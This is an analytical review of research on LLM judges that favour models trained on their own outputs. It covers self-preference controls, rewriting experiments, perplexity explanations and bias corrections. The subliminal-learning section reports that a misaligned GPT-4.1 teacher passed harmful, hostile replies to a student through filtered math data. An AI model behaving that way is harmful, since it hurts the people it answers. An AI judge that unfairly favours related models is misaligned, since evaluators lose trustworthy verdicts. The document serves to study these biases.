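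Vicuna's link to the judge is fairly loose, too. Its developers trained it before GPT-4 Preview existed, using conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The teacher and judge are therefore different models from the same family, a relationship that produced less leakage in the training experiments.

Li and colleagues explain that few teachers and students are publicly documented, and that rejudging every leaderboard entry would cost too much. A smaller check would be affordable, in which a second judge could compare the answers of the Vicunas and a few similarly ranked models that did not learn from GPT output. Ten models would need about 8,000 comparisons, fewer than Awuni and colleagues collected for their study of model families.

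The paper shows that the conditions for preference leakage are common. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge, and all three included models trained on GPT output.

Even a clear rise on a leaderboard might be partly deserved. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a similar problem in search, where the same language model helps build a system and then grades it. Reordering search results with such a judge improved them by human assessment as well. A model that learns from its judge may therefore improve and also get too much credit, and its leaderboard position doesn't show how much of the rise comes from each.

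### A test on newer models

Li and colleagues' main experiments used judges from 2024. In October 2026, DeShong and colleagues published a test with much newer judges. They were building a small model to coach dental hygiene trainees, which reads a clinical scenario and a trainee's response and gives feedback. They wanted to screen possible judges for bias before asking dental experts to review anything.

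Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios, each with feedback. The researchers set aside 200 for testing and used the rest to fine-tune two models, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained three versions of each model, on 1,000, 2,000 and all 3,800 of the remaining examples, less a tenth held back to monitor training. Each of the six resulting coaches then gave feedback on the 200 test scenarios, for a total of 1,200 responses.

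Five judges scored every response on seven measures. Two of the judges were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and three were open models of about 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. Six of the measures ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The seventh recorded whether the response contained an invented claim, or hallucination.

The test for preference leakage compares Claude with GPT. Let $C(n)$ and $G(n)$ be the average scores that they give to a coach trained on $n$ examples. The researchers calculated

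$$[C(3800)-G(3800)]-[C(1000)-G(1000)]$$

If Claude simply gives higher scores than the other judge, the difference is the same at both sizes and cancels out. If Claude favors models trained on its text, and favors them more when they have trained on more of it, the result should be positive. For hallucination, where a higher rate is worse, it should be negative. DeShong and colleagues required the same pattern in both coaches, since both were trained on the same data.

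| Measure | Change for Qwen3-8B | Change for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.109* | −0.053* |
| Completeness | +0.071* | −0.036* |
| Faithfulness to the scenario | −0.026 | −0.071* |
| Relevance | +0.002 | +0.015* |
| Following instructions | −0.042* | +0.002 |
| Safety | +0.003 | −0.066* |
| Hallucination rate | −0.030 | +0.175* |

An asterisk marks a change whose 95 percent interval excludes zero. Of the nine marked changes, three go in the predicted direction and six go the other way. No measure shows the predicted change in both coaches, so DeShong and colleagues report no evidence of bias toward models trained on Claude's text. They also found no sign that the Qwen or Granite judge favored the coach from its own family.

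Nine of the 14 intervals exclude zero, while luck in the choice of scenarios should produce fewer than one. So something did change with the amount of training data. But Granite's correctness gap fell from 0.200 to 0.098 and then rose to 0.148, whereas a steadily accumulating bias would keep growing. The researchers trained each coach only once, so some of these changes may come from differences between training runs.

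Broken responses explain part of one result. Eleven of the 200 responses from the fully trained Qwen coach continued with repeated or unrelated text until they reached the length limit, while none did at the smallest training size. Claude marked such responses down by 0.68 on instruction following, and GPT by only 0.28. That difference of 0.4, on 5.5 percent of the responses, lowers the average by about 0.02, or half of the change in the table.

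### What the null result can rule out

The test can detect only a bias that grows between 1,000 and 3,800 examples. A coach may well pick up Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, which it goes through three times. Claude would then favor the coach equally at every training size, and the calculation would subtract the whole bias. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect a constant bias because all their data came from one source. Training the same two models on feedback that GPT wrote for the same scenarios would fix this.

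GPT-6.1 Sol is also an awkward model to compare Claude with, because it reported hallucinations in 39 percent of the fully trained Qwen coach's responses, while the other judges reported them in 4.5 to 20 percent. In 39 responses across the two fully trained coaches, it was the only judge to report a hallucination. It may have caught real errors that the others missed, but confirming this would require expert labels. The Gemma judge had already scored the same responses, so repeating the calculation with Gemma in GPT's place would require no new judging.

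Many scores were close to the maximum, which could hide a bias or even reverse its apparent direction. On safety, Claude gave the top score to 88 percent of the responses from all six coaches, while GPT gave it to 47 percent. As a coach improves, GPT's scores have more room to rise than Claude's, so the gap between them shrinks even if Claude is biased. This may explain Granite's safety result.

The answer key could also hide leakage. To score correctness and completeness, the judges compared each response with feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. Any judge following those instructions, including GPT, would tend to reward a coach for making the same points as Claude. Comparing Claude's scores with GPT's can't reveal credit that both judges give.

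The study therefore provides some evidence against a large bias that grows with the amount of Claude-written data, but little evidence about a moderate, constant one. The judges also scored responses one at a time, and Schaffelder and Gatt found that self-preference nearly disappeared in that format. In addition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a later version of the teacher, not the teacher itself.

### Favoritism or error

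A judge that picks a related model's worse answer may be bad at the question rather than biased. Roytburg and colleagues raise this objection to studies of self-preference and control for it with a matched-answer baseline.

Suppose a judge answered 100 questions wrongly and a rival answered them correctly. When comparing the answers, the judge picks its own on 40 questions, and a typical study counts all 40 as self-preference.

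The baseline replaces the judge's own wrong answers with a third model's. If the judge votes for those 36 times, error accounts for 36 of the original 40 votes and favoritism for at most four.

In symbols, let $v_J(y,r)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $y$ over the better answer $r$. If $y_J$ is the judge's own inferior answer and $y_K$ is another model's, the excess is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v_J(y_J,r)-v_J(y_K,r)\,]$$

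Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies. One of them, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), used questions with checkable answers. It found that strong models favor themselves more, but that much of this favoritism is deserved because their answers are better. The undeserved part persisted especially where the judge had itself answered the question badly. Another of the four, by Chen and colleagues, measured quality by other models' verdicts. Neither study controlled for this kind of error.

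### Checking the headline figures

The paper gives several summaries of its results, and they don't agree. We can check them against its main results table, which lists 54 experiments, each with one judge on one kind of task.

| Published summary | What the 54 experiments show |
|---|---|
| Error accounts for 89.6 percent of measured self-preference, on average | Correct for 50 experiments; the average over all 54 is 93.5 percent |
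| 51 percent of the findings remain significant | 28 experiments, or 52 percent |
| 50 percent lose significance | 26 experiments, or 48 percent |
| 44 percent show no bias or a negative one | 21 experiments, or 39 percent |

The 89.6 percent is an average of relative reductions that excludes the four experiments on news summaries. The abstract instead applies the figure to the findings that remain significant, which nearly reverses its meaning. The lay summary on Roytburg and colleagues' conference page describes it as the share of reported cases without true self-preference, which can't be right either, because about half of the experiments still show a significant excess.

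Across the same 50 experiments, judges gave an average of 39 percent of the vote to their own inferior answers and 34 percent to other models' inferior answers, a difference of about five points. In the 28 experiments with significant results, the average difference was about ten points.

Larger judges also tend to show a larger excess. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it was 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess on that test, at 23.3 points, though it had favored its own students least in Li and colleagues' experiments. A judge's self-preference may therefore be a poor predictor of its preference leakage.

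The baseline has a weakness, because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter ways of matching them. Averaged over three tests, Llama-3.3-70B's excess was 4 points with all the available substitute models, 13 when the substitute had to give the same wrong answer, and 2 when it had to be one of the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Error still seems to explain most of the votes overall, but the figure for any single judge is much less certain.

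The summary experiments had no answer key, so GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. GPT-5 is from the same family as the judges being tested, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If it favored their writing, some of their inferior summaries would have been left out of the test, and the ones included would be unusually weak. That might help explain why the judges chose other models' summaries more often.

### How far the objection reaches

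The preference leakage score is less affected by this kind of error because it uses all the questions, including those the judge can assess competently, and because random guessing by both judges lowers the score.

The score can be positive without favoritism if one judge is more accurate than the other. If GPT-4o's student deserves 60 percent of the wins, a GPT-4o that judges perfectly will give it 60 percent and a Gemini that guesses at random will give it 50 percent. The score is then about 10 percent.

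But guessing can move a win rate only toward 50 percent, not past it. In the opening example, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1 percent of the wins, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8 percent. Whatever the student's true win rate, at least one of these figures is on the wrong side of 50 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain this over 805 questions, so at least one judge must have a consistent preference that the other lacks.

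The results for the Mistral students of LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini are harder to interpret. Gemini gave LLaMA-3.3's student 22.6 percent of the wins, and LLaMA-3.3 gave it 39.5 percent. Both judges preferred Gemini's student, so Gemini could be right while LLaMA-3.3 picks at random on about 60 percent of the questions. The score alone can't rule this out, but human verdicts can help.

Li and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from AlpacaEval and had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers. The annotators agreed with one another 78.6 percent of the time on average, and the majority decided each comparison. The table shows the percentage of wins for the student named first. All the judges compared answers to the same 100 questions.

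| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 17.1 |

In the last row, the human verdict was much closer to LLaMA-3.3's than to Gemini's, so it is unlikely that Gemini's verdict was accurate and LLaMA-3.3's was a guess.

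Compared with human judgments, Gemini overrated its own student by 12.8 points against GPT-4o's student and by 18.9 against LLaMA's. GPT-4o overrated its student by 5.4 and 5.8 points. LLaMA-3.3 overrated its student by 3 points in one comparison and underrated it by 10.1 in the other.

These figures look less striking because the judges also differed from people on pairs that didn't include their own student, by 3.6 points for LLaMA-3.3, 10 for GPT-4o and 14.2 for Gemini. GPT-4o's extra credit for its own student is no larger than its 10-point difference on those pairs.

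Gemini's 18.9 points are also hard to interpret. Gemini underrated LLaMA's student by 14.2 points against GPT-4o's student, even though neither student was its own, so a general tendency to underrate LLaMA's student could account for much of the gap. Gemini's 12.8 points against GPT-4o's student are better evidence of favoritism. If Gemini and the annotators disagreed on 30 of the 100 questions, the 12.8 points have a standard error of about five points and are probably not due to chance. GPT-4o's five or six points could easily be due to chance.

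Preference leakage could also affect the matched-answer baseline. For GPT-4, the substitute answers came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. If any of these models were trained on GPT-4's output, and GPT-4 favors such models, subtracting the baseline would remove that favoritism as if it were ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues found that removing substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference, but substitutes trained on the judge's output can't be removed if no one knows which they are. Some of the apparent error in their study could therefore be preference leakage.

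### A fairer test

The baseline would suit preference leakage well if the matched answers came from students with known teachers. Researchers could train two copies of one base model, one on answers from teacher $A$ and the other on answers from teacher $B$. They would give both students questions with known answers and keep the questions that both get wrong. $A$ would then compare each student's wrong answer with the same correct answer, written by a person or an unrelated model.

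If $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two students' wrong answers and $r$ is the correct one, the excess is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v_A(y_A,r)-v_A(y_B,r)\,]$$

The two comparisons have the same judge, question and correct answer and differ only in the student, so the judge's general tendency to make mistakes on such questions cancels out. For example, if $A$ votes for its own student's wrong answers on 38 of 100 questions and for the other student's on 30, the excess is eight percentage points.

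Some of those points might come from more convincing answers rather than favoritism. To check, a third judge, as unrelated to both teachers as possible, could evaluate the same comparisons. If it chooses the two students' wrong answers 33 and 31 times, the first student's answers are probably a little more persuasive, which leaves six points unexplained. Using $B$ for this correction would be a mistake because $B$ may favor its own student. The result would then combine two judges' biases, as the preference leakage score does.

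Matching the wrong answers more closely would help show where the favor comes from. If both students give the same wrong answer, a judge that shares the mistake should accept it from either one, so any remaining excess probably comes from style or explanation. Comparing this with the excess for all wrong answers would indicate how much shared mistakes contribute. Researchers could also pair each student's correct answer with the same wrong one, to see whether the judge picks the correct answer more often when its own student wrote it.

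A useful version would need far more than 100 questions. If the judge's two votes differ on three questions in ten, detecting a five-point excess with 80 percent probability requires about 950 matched questions. The third judge's correction adds noise, which could double that number if its votes vary as much. Small students make many mistakes, so it should be easy to find enough wrong answers in mathematics or programming. The test would also need several copies of each student to separate the teacher's influence from differences between training runs.

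Open-ended questions would take more work because people would have to decide when both students' answers are worse than the reference. Li and colleagues' annotations can't be reused for this, since the annotators compared the students' answers only with each other.

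## What students inherit and what judges respond to

A judge can favor a student because of its teacher only if the student's answers carry some trace of the teacher and the judge rewards it. The related judge also has to reward that trace more than other judges do. If a student learned to write long answers and every judge favored long answers equally, its win rate would rise under all of them and the preference leakage score would stay about the same.

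### Telling students apart

There is good evidence for the trace. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model often used to sort texts, to identify which of three students, each with a different teacher, had written an answer. They trained it on 80 percent of the answers and tested it on the rest, where it was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

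This classifier was trained on the students' own answers, so it shows that the students differ from one another, but not that each one resembles its teacher. For example, GPT-4o's student might be recognizable by a mistake that GPT-4o never makes.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested directly whether student models write like their teachers. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to summarize, answer questions and follow instructions, using the outputs of five open teacher models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma lines. They then trained classifiers to identify which teacher wrote a text and applied them to the students' texts. This can work only if the students' texts share features with their teacher's.

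The best classifier replaced each word with its part of speech and recorded which of the 50 most common four-word patterns a text contained. For example, "A gripping story about" and "the quiet town near" both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. Averaged over seven datasets, this classifier identified the right teacher 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a classifier based on word sequences, 44 percent for a BERT classifier and 20 percent for guessing.

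Simpler methods that measured how similar a student's text was to each teacher's did hardly better than chance at identifying the teacher. So the trace is real but faint, at least in GPT-2. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning or a mixture of teachers could obscure it, and commercial models usually involve both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that no reader would find in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl 12 percent of the time before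 fine-tuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift.

Students also picked up harmful traits this way. One teacher, a GPT-4.1 model that gave harmful advice after training on insecure code, wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every wrong answer and every sign of bad intent. The student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful or hostile replies to about 8 percent of neutral questions, compared with under 1 percent for the control students.

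The effect depends on the two models starting from the same initialization. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, did not reliably pass preferences to each other. The only pair of different models that did was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialization.

A theorem in the paper explains why the starting point matters, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Learning the trait moves the teacher by a small step $\Delta_T$, which lowers some loss $L$ (here, one that is low when the model names owls). Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some unrelated input changes with its weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output on that input has then shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one step toward matching that output under squared error, with step size $\eta$,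 its weights move by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, and it also lowers $L$ unless $J\Delta_T$ is zero, even though the input had nothing to do with owls. The argument applies only when both models have the same $J$. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so the inner product of the two steps can be positive or negative.

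Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models. The traits they studied were also simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of their work, and a liking for owls is much simpler than a writing style.

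Subliminal learning can't explain the main leakage results. The students were built on Mistral and Qwen and trained on outputs from GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA-3.3, so no student shared a base model with its teacher. The students must have learned from patterns that can transfer between different base models.

In the inheritance experiments, one Mistral model taught another, so the two shared a base. Some of the favor that remained after the extra generation may have passed through this hidden route. If so, leakage would fade faster along chains of unrelated base models, which are more common when one company trains on another's outputs. Repeating the experiment with a Qwen model as the second student would test this.

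### Do judges recognize their students?

In research on self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it. A judge might favor its students' text for the same reason.

Li and colleagues tested whether judges could recognize answers from their students, the models trained on data the judges had produced. In one version, they gave the judge a question and an answer and asked whether the answer came from its student. In the other, they gave it two answers and asked which one came from its student. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

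| Judge | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 41.8 | 29.8 |

Li and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, which is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini, but LLaMA-3.3's 29.8 percent is too low for that. It was wrong about 70 percent of the time, so it was responding to some real difference between the students but misidentifying its own. Perhaps it attributed the better answer to its own student, which would usually be wrong because its students lost most of their comparisons.

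Gemini clearly preferred its Mistral student on AlpacaEval, but when asked to pick out that student's answer, it was right only 44 percent of the time. If the recognition test used pairs similar to those in AlpacaEval, Gemini favored answers it could not identify as its student's.

BERT trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the judges had no examples, so the comparison with BERT's 82.4 percent is less informative than it seems. Judges also have no record of which models trained on their outputs, which gives them little basis for answering the question. The test does rule out the possibility that judges knowingly favor their students.

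GPT-4o may mistake a student's answer for its own if the student writes like GPT-4o. Li and colleagues did not rule this out, because they asked the judge only about students, not whether it thought it had written the answer itself.

Pombal and colleagues asked that question, though about self-preference. They had each of nine open judges predict whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by that prediction. The table gives the ratio of judges' leniency toward their own failures to their leniency toward unrelated models' failures, so 1 means no bias. The last column is relevant to familiarity because it includes only the quarter of texts that were most predictable to each judge.

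| Benchmark | Judge recognized its own answer | Judge did not recognize it | Most predictable quarter of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

On code, judges were much more lenient toward their own failures when they recognized them as their own, and stricter than usual when they didn't. The gap on IFEval was small enough to be due to chance.

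This is consistent with recognition causing the bias, but it is also possible that a judge that thinks a program looks right is more inclined both to pass it and to claim it. Since Pombal and colleagues asked about every output, they could help decide between these explanations by checking whether judges also overrate other models' answers that they wrongly claim as their own. That check would be more informative about students than the published split, because a student's answer is the kind of text that a judge might wrongly claim.

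### Rewriting the answers

A judge can favor a model's writing without being able to identify the model. To test whether preference leakage depends on style, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. Separate rewrites removed style (tone, sentence rhythm, and punctuation habits), format, or wording (choice of synonyms and phrase order), and were meant to preserve the meaning. These are the resulting preference leakage scores, in percent.

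| Answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 17.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Wording removed | 11.2 | 2.4 | 18.2 |

For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut the score by about half, and removing format cut it by nearly as much. For LLaMA and Gemini, removing either one cut it by less than a quarter, and changing the wording made almost no difference. The scores for GPT and LLaMA were already low, so they could not fall much.

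This is the most direct evidence we have about the mechanism in students, because the experimenters changed a feature and saw the leakage change. The result also agrees with Wadhwa and colleagues' findings about the trace. Replacing a word with a synonym usually doesn't change its part of speech, so sentence patterns that identify a teacher would survive a change of wording better than a change of style.

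The three features aren't cleanly separated, though. For GPT and Gemini, the three reductions add up to 22.5 points, more than the original 17.5, so each rewrite must have removed some of what the others did. This is probably because every rewrite put both students' answers into Qwen's words, regardless of the instructions. Qwen, an 8-billion-parameter model, may also have introduced errors, which would make the verdicts noisier and the scores lower. The experiment needed a control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without being told to remove any particular feature.

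That objection has limited force, because rewriting the wording doesn't automatically lower the score. It left the score for LLaMA and Gemini at 18.2 percent.

Li and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than their table supports. They conclude that GPT judges respond mainly to style and LLaMA judges more to format, but in the pair with LLaMA and Gemini, the effects of removing style and removing format differ by a tenth of a percentage point. They also call the effect of wording minor, but for GPT and Gemini, changing the wording removed more than a third of the leakage.

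Awuni and colleagues found that, among existing models, stylistic similarity between judge and candidate did not predict the judge's support, which seems to count against the idea that judges respond to style. But their measure compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning and general manner. They point out that it doesn't isolate features such as headings, lists or hedging, which the rewriting experiment suggests are the ones that matter.

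### Familiar text

Another possibility is that judges favor whatever text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For a judge $J$ reading an answer of $n$ tokens to a prompt $s$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_J(u_j\mid s,u_1,\dots,u_{j-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the judge's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own text, so a judge that prefers low-perplexity text would favor its own output even without recognizing it.

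The best-known test of this explanation is *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025). The researchers used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. The researchers then examined how verdicts varied with perplexity. Most of the judges preferred low-perplexity answers, several of them more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference for most judges.

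They concluded that the bias comes from familiarity, and if so, it would extend to students. But OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity, so the judge with the strongest self-preference is missing from this part of the study. One of the judges they could measure, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the explanation because it preferred low-perplexity text more than people did but underrated its own answers.

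Awuni and colleagues applied the idea to model families. They calculated how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to each judge. Perplexity was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for answers from other families. When they added this difference to the regression that predicts a judge's support, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Being in the same family raised a candidate's odds of support by 35 percent before the adjustment and 12 percent after it.

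Awuni and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. In this type of regression, simply adding a predictor can change the other coefficients, so the drop can't be read as a share of the preference. A more serious problem is that familiarity and preference may have a common cause. If the Qwen models learned from the same examples of good answers, the sibling's answers would be predictable to the Qwen judge, which would also rate them highly because they match the standard it learned. Predictability would then correlate with approval without causing it. Familiar text might also be better in ways that the judge rightly rewards.

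To show that predictability causes a judge's preference, an experiment would have to vary how predictable answers are to the judge while keeping their quality the same. Nobody in this literature has done so.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing texts with similar perplexity. If it did, the ratio in the last column of their table should be 1. The ratio was 1.48 on code, so something besides familiarity contributes there. It was barely above 1 on medical texts, at 1.03, and slightly below 1 on IFEval. They could draw conclusions only from the most predictable quarter of texts, because a judge's own answers rarely fall outside it. Even within that quarter, a judge's own texts may be more familiar than the rest, so the matching is rough. The study weakens the claim that perplexity fully explains self-preference, but its evidence is strong only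 for code.

All of this concerns judges reading their own text or their siblings'. The familiarity explanation has a further problem for students, because a student's text may not be familiar to its teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues expected teachers to give the lowest perplexity to their own students' text, but they often didn't. Gemma gave much higher perplexity to summaries from a model trained on its outputs.

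The way students learn helps to explain this. Fine-tuning penalizes a student for giving low probability to text that the teacher wrote, but does not directly penalize it for giving high probability to text that the teacher would never write. A weak student such as GPT-2 can therefore pick up many of its teacher's habits and still produce sentences to which the teacher gives low probability. Stronger students should produce fewer such sentences, so the result may not carry over to the models in the leakage experiments.

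Raw perplexity is also a poor guide to lineage because it depends on how predictable a text is to models in general. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, raw likelihood did not identify the right teacher for any of seven real distilled models, while likelihood measured against a reference model identified it for all seven. A judge that simply prefers text with low raw perplexity may therefore favor a plain, conventional answer over one from its own student.

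### Which explanation fits students best

Inherited style and format are the best-supported explanation for why judges favor their students. A classifier can detect the teacher's habits in a student's text, and removing some of those habits reduces the leakage. No comparable experiment shows that judges favor this text because they recognize it as their student's. Judges are poor at guessing which text came from their student, which counts against that explanation, at least in the form that Li and colleagues tested.

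Familiarity may be why a judge rewards a certain style, so the two explanations may be compatible. When Qwen rewrote the answers, it changed both how they looked and how predictable they were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the judges responded to the loss of formatting or of familiarity. Researchers could separate the two by using open models as both teachers and judges. They could then measure each judge's perplexity on both students' answers, before and after rewriting, and see whether the leakage changes with the perplexity or the format.

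Much of the leakage remains after any single feature is removed. Removing style left about half the leakage between GPT and Gemini, and more than three quarters of it between LLaMA and Gemini. Nobody removed style, format and wording together, so we don't know how much would be left. Some of the remainder probably comes from the answers' content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve. A student may learn its teacher's choice and order of points as well as its mistakes. Some of the remainder may also be disagreement about quality, since Gemini rated LLaMA's students lower than people did even when Gemini's own student wasn't competing.

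The hardest result to explain is the near-zero score for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3. BERT's accuracy makes it less likely that, as one suggestion had it, their students write too much alike for either judge to tell them apart. Each student contributed a third of the answers, so a classifier that always recognized Gemini's student but guessed between the other two would score 67 percent. To reach 82.4 percent, BERT must have identified GPT-4o's and LLaMA's students correctly at least 74 percent of the time. The two students do write differently, yet neither judge favored its own student much. Either the features that distinguish them don't affect these judges' choices, or both judges favor the same features.

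## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

Judges may reward a style that students inherit. Rewriting answers to remove that style cut the leakage by about half in one pair of students. A developer who trains a judge can also use a second model to correct the judge's training data. But most people who use a judge didn't train it, and rewriting all the answers may change their quality. These users can more easily change the judge's instructions, adjust its verdicts afterward or add more judges.

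### Correcting one judge's verdicts

Li and colleagues compared five corrections on pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one, apparently with GPT-4 as the judge. Their measure, error bias, shows how far the judge's mistakes favor one side. If $T$ is the model that the judge may favor and $O$ is its opponent, the error bias is

$$\frac{\text{judge picks } T \text{, people picked } O}{\text{people picked } O}-\frac{\text{judge picks } O \text{, people picked } T}{\text{people picked } T}$$

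where each term is a number of comparisons. Suppose people preferred $O$ in 100 comparisons and $T$ in another 100. If the judge wrongly picks $T$ 40 times and wrongly picks $O$ 22 times, the error bias is 40 − 22 = 18 percentage points. The uncorrected judge's score was almost the same.

| Correction | How it works | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Warning | The instructions tell the judge not to favor itself | 18.3 |
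| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge explains its reasoning before deciding | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | New wording for the prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| Global correction | One adjustment for all verdicts, estimated from other comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual correction | A separate adjustment for each kind of case, estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the contextual correction made a large difference. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons or margins of error, so the changes of one to three points may be noise. With 100 comparisons of each kind, as in the example, the 95 percent interval for an error bias of 18 would run from about 5 to 31.

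The global correction's failure is odd, because making a judge harsher on $T$ lowers the first fraction and raises the second, so some single adjustment should bring the error bias close to zero. The adjustment estimated from the other comparisons was evidently wrong for the test cases, perhaps because the bias varies with the kind of question.

The paper also describes the compared pairs in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the experiment measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its student's, which is self-preference, not preference leakage.

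In that case, some of the 17.8 points may not be favoritism. GPT-4 is much stronger than Vicuna, so it probably wins by wide margins and loses narrowly. Even a fair judge makes more mistakes on close calls, and most of the close calls would be cases that GPT-4 should have lost. This might also explain why paraphrasing made so little difference.

A low error bias doesn't guarantee good judging, either. A judge that flips a coin has an error bias of zero, because it is wrong half the time on both sides. In the example, a correction that changed the 40 and 22 mistakes to 33 and 26 would lower the error bias to 7 and remove three mistakes overall. One that changed them to 45 and 38 would also lower it to 7, but add 21 mistakes. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy, so we can't tell whether the contextual correction made the verdicts better or only spread the mistakes more evenly.

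### What the best correction requires

A judge's own verdicts can't show how many of its student's wins are deserved, so estimating the size of the correction requires human verdicts or another trusted standard, such as running the code in programming tasks.

The contextual correction needs such labels for every kind of case. With 200 labeled comparisons, the uncertainty is about 13 points either way, as in the example above. Reaching the same precision for each of ten kinds of question would take 2,000 labels.

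The correction also requires knowing which model is the judge's student, because it moves verdicts away from that model. It would create a bias against a model that never learned from the judge. With enough human labels, we could instead measure the judge's bias toward each model separately, without knowing which ones learned from it. But every new model would then need its own labels, and avoiding human labeling is the main reason for using a language-model judge.

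### Remedies tested on other biases

Other researchers have tested remedies for related biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies only self-preference. The researchers had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the other models', and three showed little preference.

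For four models with strong self-preference, the judge chose separately which answer was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer. The answer that won most of these five choices won the comparison. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average, but much of that came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9 percent. The average reduction for the other three was 10 or 19 percent, depending on how the paper calculated the 31.5 percent figure.

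Asking the judge to reason before deciding sometimes slightly increased self-preference in this study, while Li and colleagues found a small improvement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared remedies for several biases across five judges. Requiring reasoning improved a Claude judge's results on MT-Bench by 7.3 points, but no method significantly improved GPT-4o's.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from general taste by subtracting a baseline measured on comparisons between other models' answers. In each pair, one answer is designated in advance, and the baseline is how often the judge picks it in both orders. Because either answer can be the designated one, the baseline equals, on average, half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its taste. If a judge likes headings and uses them itself, that taste therefore still counts as self-preference.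 The same taste would benefit students that copy the headings, so the five-choice method might also reduce preference leakage, but nobody has tested it on students.

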